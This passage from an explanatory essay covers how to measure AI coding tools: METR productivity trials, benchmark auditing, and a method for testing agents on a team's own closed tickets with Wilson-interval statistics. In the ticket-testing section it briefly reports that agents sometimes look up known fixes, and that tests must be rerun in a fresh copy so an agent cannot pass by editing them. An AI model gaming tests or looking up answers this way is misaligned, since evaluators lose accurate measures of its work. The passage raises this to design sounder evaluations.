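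Productivity studies can also rely on self-contained tasks. One experiment found that AI made developers 56% faster, but its only task was to write a basic web server that passed a set of visible tests, so it had the same weakness as HumanEval.

### Why the 2025 result is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

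METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving is zero.

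Other problems were harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about experts working in early 2025 on projects they knew well.

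METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone used AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. One research task is weak evidence about programming in general, but the design suits a company that has already decided to use AI and only needs to choose which tool to buy.

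### Correct code and faster work

Neither a pass rate nor a productivity trial can stand in for the other. In METR's first trial, the quality of the code was similar with and without AI, but the time was not. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and a developer who uses AI spends R minutes writing the request and reviewing the result, and starts again by hand whenever the result is wrong, the average time is

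R + (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance that the AI's code is correct. Suppose a change to the invoice program takes an hour by hand and the tool gets 60% of such changes right. If requesting and reviewing take 15 minutes, the average is 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes, a saving of about a third. If they take 40 minutes, because the developer has to read hundreds of unfamiliar lines, the average is 64 minutes and the tool wastes time. The pass rate is 60% in both cases.

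The formula may help explain METR's first result, because experts in a project do the work quickly by hand and demanding projects need careful review. The formula also assumes that developers notice every mistake, but those who skip the review will look very productive until the mistakes turn up.

A coding tool may save time for one person while someone else has to check the output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of code changes, tickets and calendars to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain didn't fully carry over into more software. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

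AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it. These figures are self-reported, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong in their own estimates by about 40 percentage points.

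### What an audit trail would cost

Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", would at least let buyers judge how far to trust the score they use to filter tools. The audit results and a note of the remaining uncertainty would have to accompany the score wherever it appears.

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't disclose what the tasks were or how they were checked. OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks after auditing SWE-bench Pro, so others can't recalculate scores with the broken tasks excluded.

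Benchmark papers currently fall far short of describing their evaluations fully. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they did this. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did the scoring alone, and points out that full disclosure doesn't make a result correct.

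The largest expense is skilled labour. OpenAI's engineers did 5,097 reviews to create SWE-bench Verified, and many flawed tasks still got through. A university group could hardly afford that, so a strict rule might leave only large companies able to publish leaderboards, and some of those companies sell the models being ranked. Benchmarks also need continual maintenance, because tasks leak and software changes. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* notes that researchers get little credit for this maintenance, and recommends grants and conference tracks to support it.

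A public list of the details that hidden tests require would help buyers, but it would also end up in the training data of the next models. Publishing the list only for retired tasks, or letting an outside auditor see the rest, would reduce this problem.

Some checks on benchmark scores take little work. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two well-maintained leaderboards using only their published files. On one airline customer-service test, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks that used the airline's database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered grading, so the leaderboard counted about half of its attempts as failures without grading them. Grading them closed the gap. Liu recommends that every leaderboard report the share of attempts it graded, which takes almost no extra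 effort.

The rule seems worth adopting in this form, with full human review only for the few benchmarks that influence many purchases. But even a perfectly audited score measures performance only on the benchmark's own tasks, so it doesn't establish whether a tool can add discounts to a particular company's invoices.

### Testing tools on a team's own tickets

To answer that question, a team can test models on its closed tickets (the bug reports and requests it has already dealt with). These come with a known solution, usually some tests, and colleagues who can judge the result. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* recommends something similar for narrow uses, with experts assessing a model's work on internal tickets.

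Companies already sell benchmarks built from a team's own code. Rajendhran describes how Superconductor, which makes a workspace for coding agents, builds them from a team's merged pull requests. For its own benchmark, Superconductor chose changes its team was proud of, and it gives agents task descriptions inferred from the finished code. Both choices probably make the tasks clearer than everyday work.

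A fairer method is to list every ticket that led to a code change in the past few months and draw 30 at random. Recent tickets are less likely to be in a model's training data. The agent should get each ticket's original wording, however vague, without any comments added after work began. If the whole ticket is "invoices need discounts", the agent gets only those words and any documents its user would normally give it.

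Next, the team has to hide the fix, because agents sometimes look it up, as both CAIS and Cursor found. The safest approach is to give the agent a copy of the files from just before the fix, with no history at all:

```bash
mkdir trial
git archive FIX^ | tar -x -C trial
cd trial && git init
```

`FIX` is the identifier of the change that closed the ticket, and `^` means the version before it. If the fix took several changes, `FIX` should be the first. The team should also block the agent's access to the company's code host, ticket system and chat, and install the library versions that the project used at the time. This setup is slightly harder than real work because the agent can't consult the older history, as it could in normal use.

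The team should check the tests before any agent starts. As in SWE-bench, the tests that came with the fix should fail on the old code and pass on the human solution, and the other tests should pass on both. If a ticket has no tests, someone can write a few from its wording. After each attempt, the team runs all the tests in a fresh copy, so that an agent can't pass by editing them. When an attempt fails, a person should look at why. A correct solution can fail because a test requires a function name nobody mentioned, and with 30 tickets there is time to correct these results by hand.

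Code that passes the tests still needs review, since METR's maintainers rejected a large share of code that had passed. Whoever normally reviews the project's code should judge each attempt without knowing which tool wrote it. Mixing in some of the original human fixes, as METR did, shows how strict the reviewer is. The team should also record how many minutes each review takes and how much more work each rejected attempt would need. It should decide in advance what counts as solved, for example that the code passes every fair test and the reviewer would merge it with at most trivial changes.

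### What thirty tickets can decide

Suppose a tool solves 18 of the 30, or 60%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit this result. For a share s of n tickets, its two ends are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s = 0.6 and n = 30, this is (0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or about 42% to 75%. The simpler standard-error formula gives a similar range here but breaks down at the extremes. If the tool had solved all 30, the simple formula would put the margin of error at zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%.

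A range of 42–75% is wide but still useful. If the supplier advertises a score of 90%, the team can be fairly sure that it won't get 90% on tickets like these. If the team had planned to let the tool close tickets without review, the dozen failures are a good reason not to. The failures may be more useful than the score, because they show whether the tool misreads vague requests, breaks other code or fails on one part of the project.

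Thirty tickets are too few to separate similar tools reliably. Suppose a second tool solves 14 of the same 30. The comparison depends on the tickets that only one tool solved. If the first tool alone solved six and the second alone solved two, equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. The first tool would need to solve all eight of these for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level. Estimating one tool's success rate to within about 5 points would take roughly 370 tickets. Running the same 30 again would help little, as with Real-SWE's ten tasks.

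The interval also assumes that future tickets will resemble the sample. The sample includes only tickets that ended in a code change, so it leaves out those the team abandoned or decided not to do. An agent that can't recognise such a request may waste a day on it. A new model can make the result obsolete within months, so it makes sense to keep the 30 tickets private and the set-up ready to run again.

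The test also can't show whether the tool saves time, because nobody timed the work without it. To find out, the team could assign new tickets at random to one tool or another and record everyone's hours, including the reviewers'. This would take a while, because a precise estimate requires many tickets. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide.
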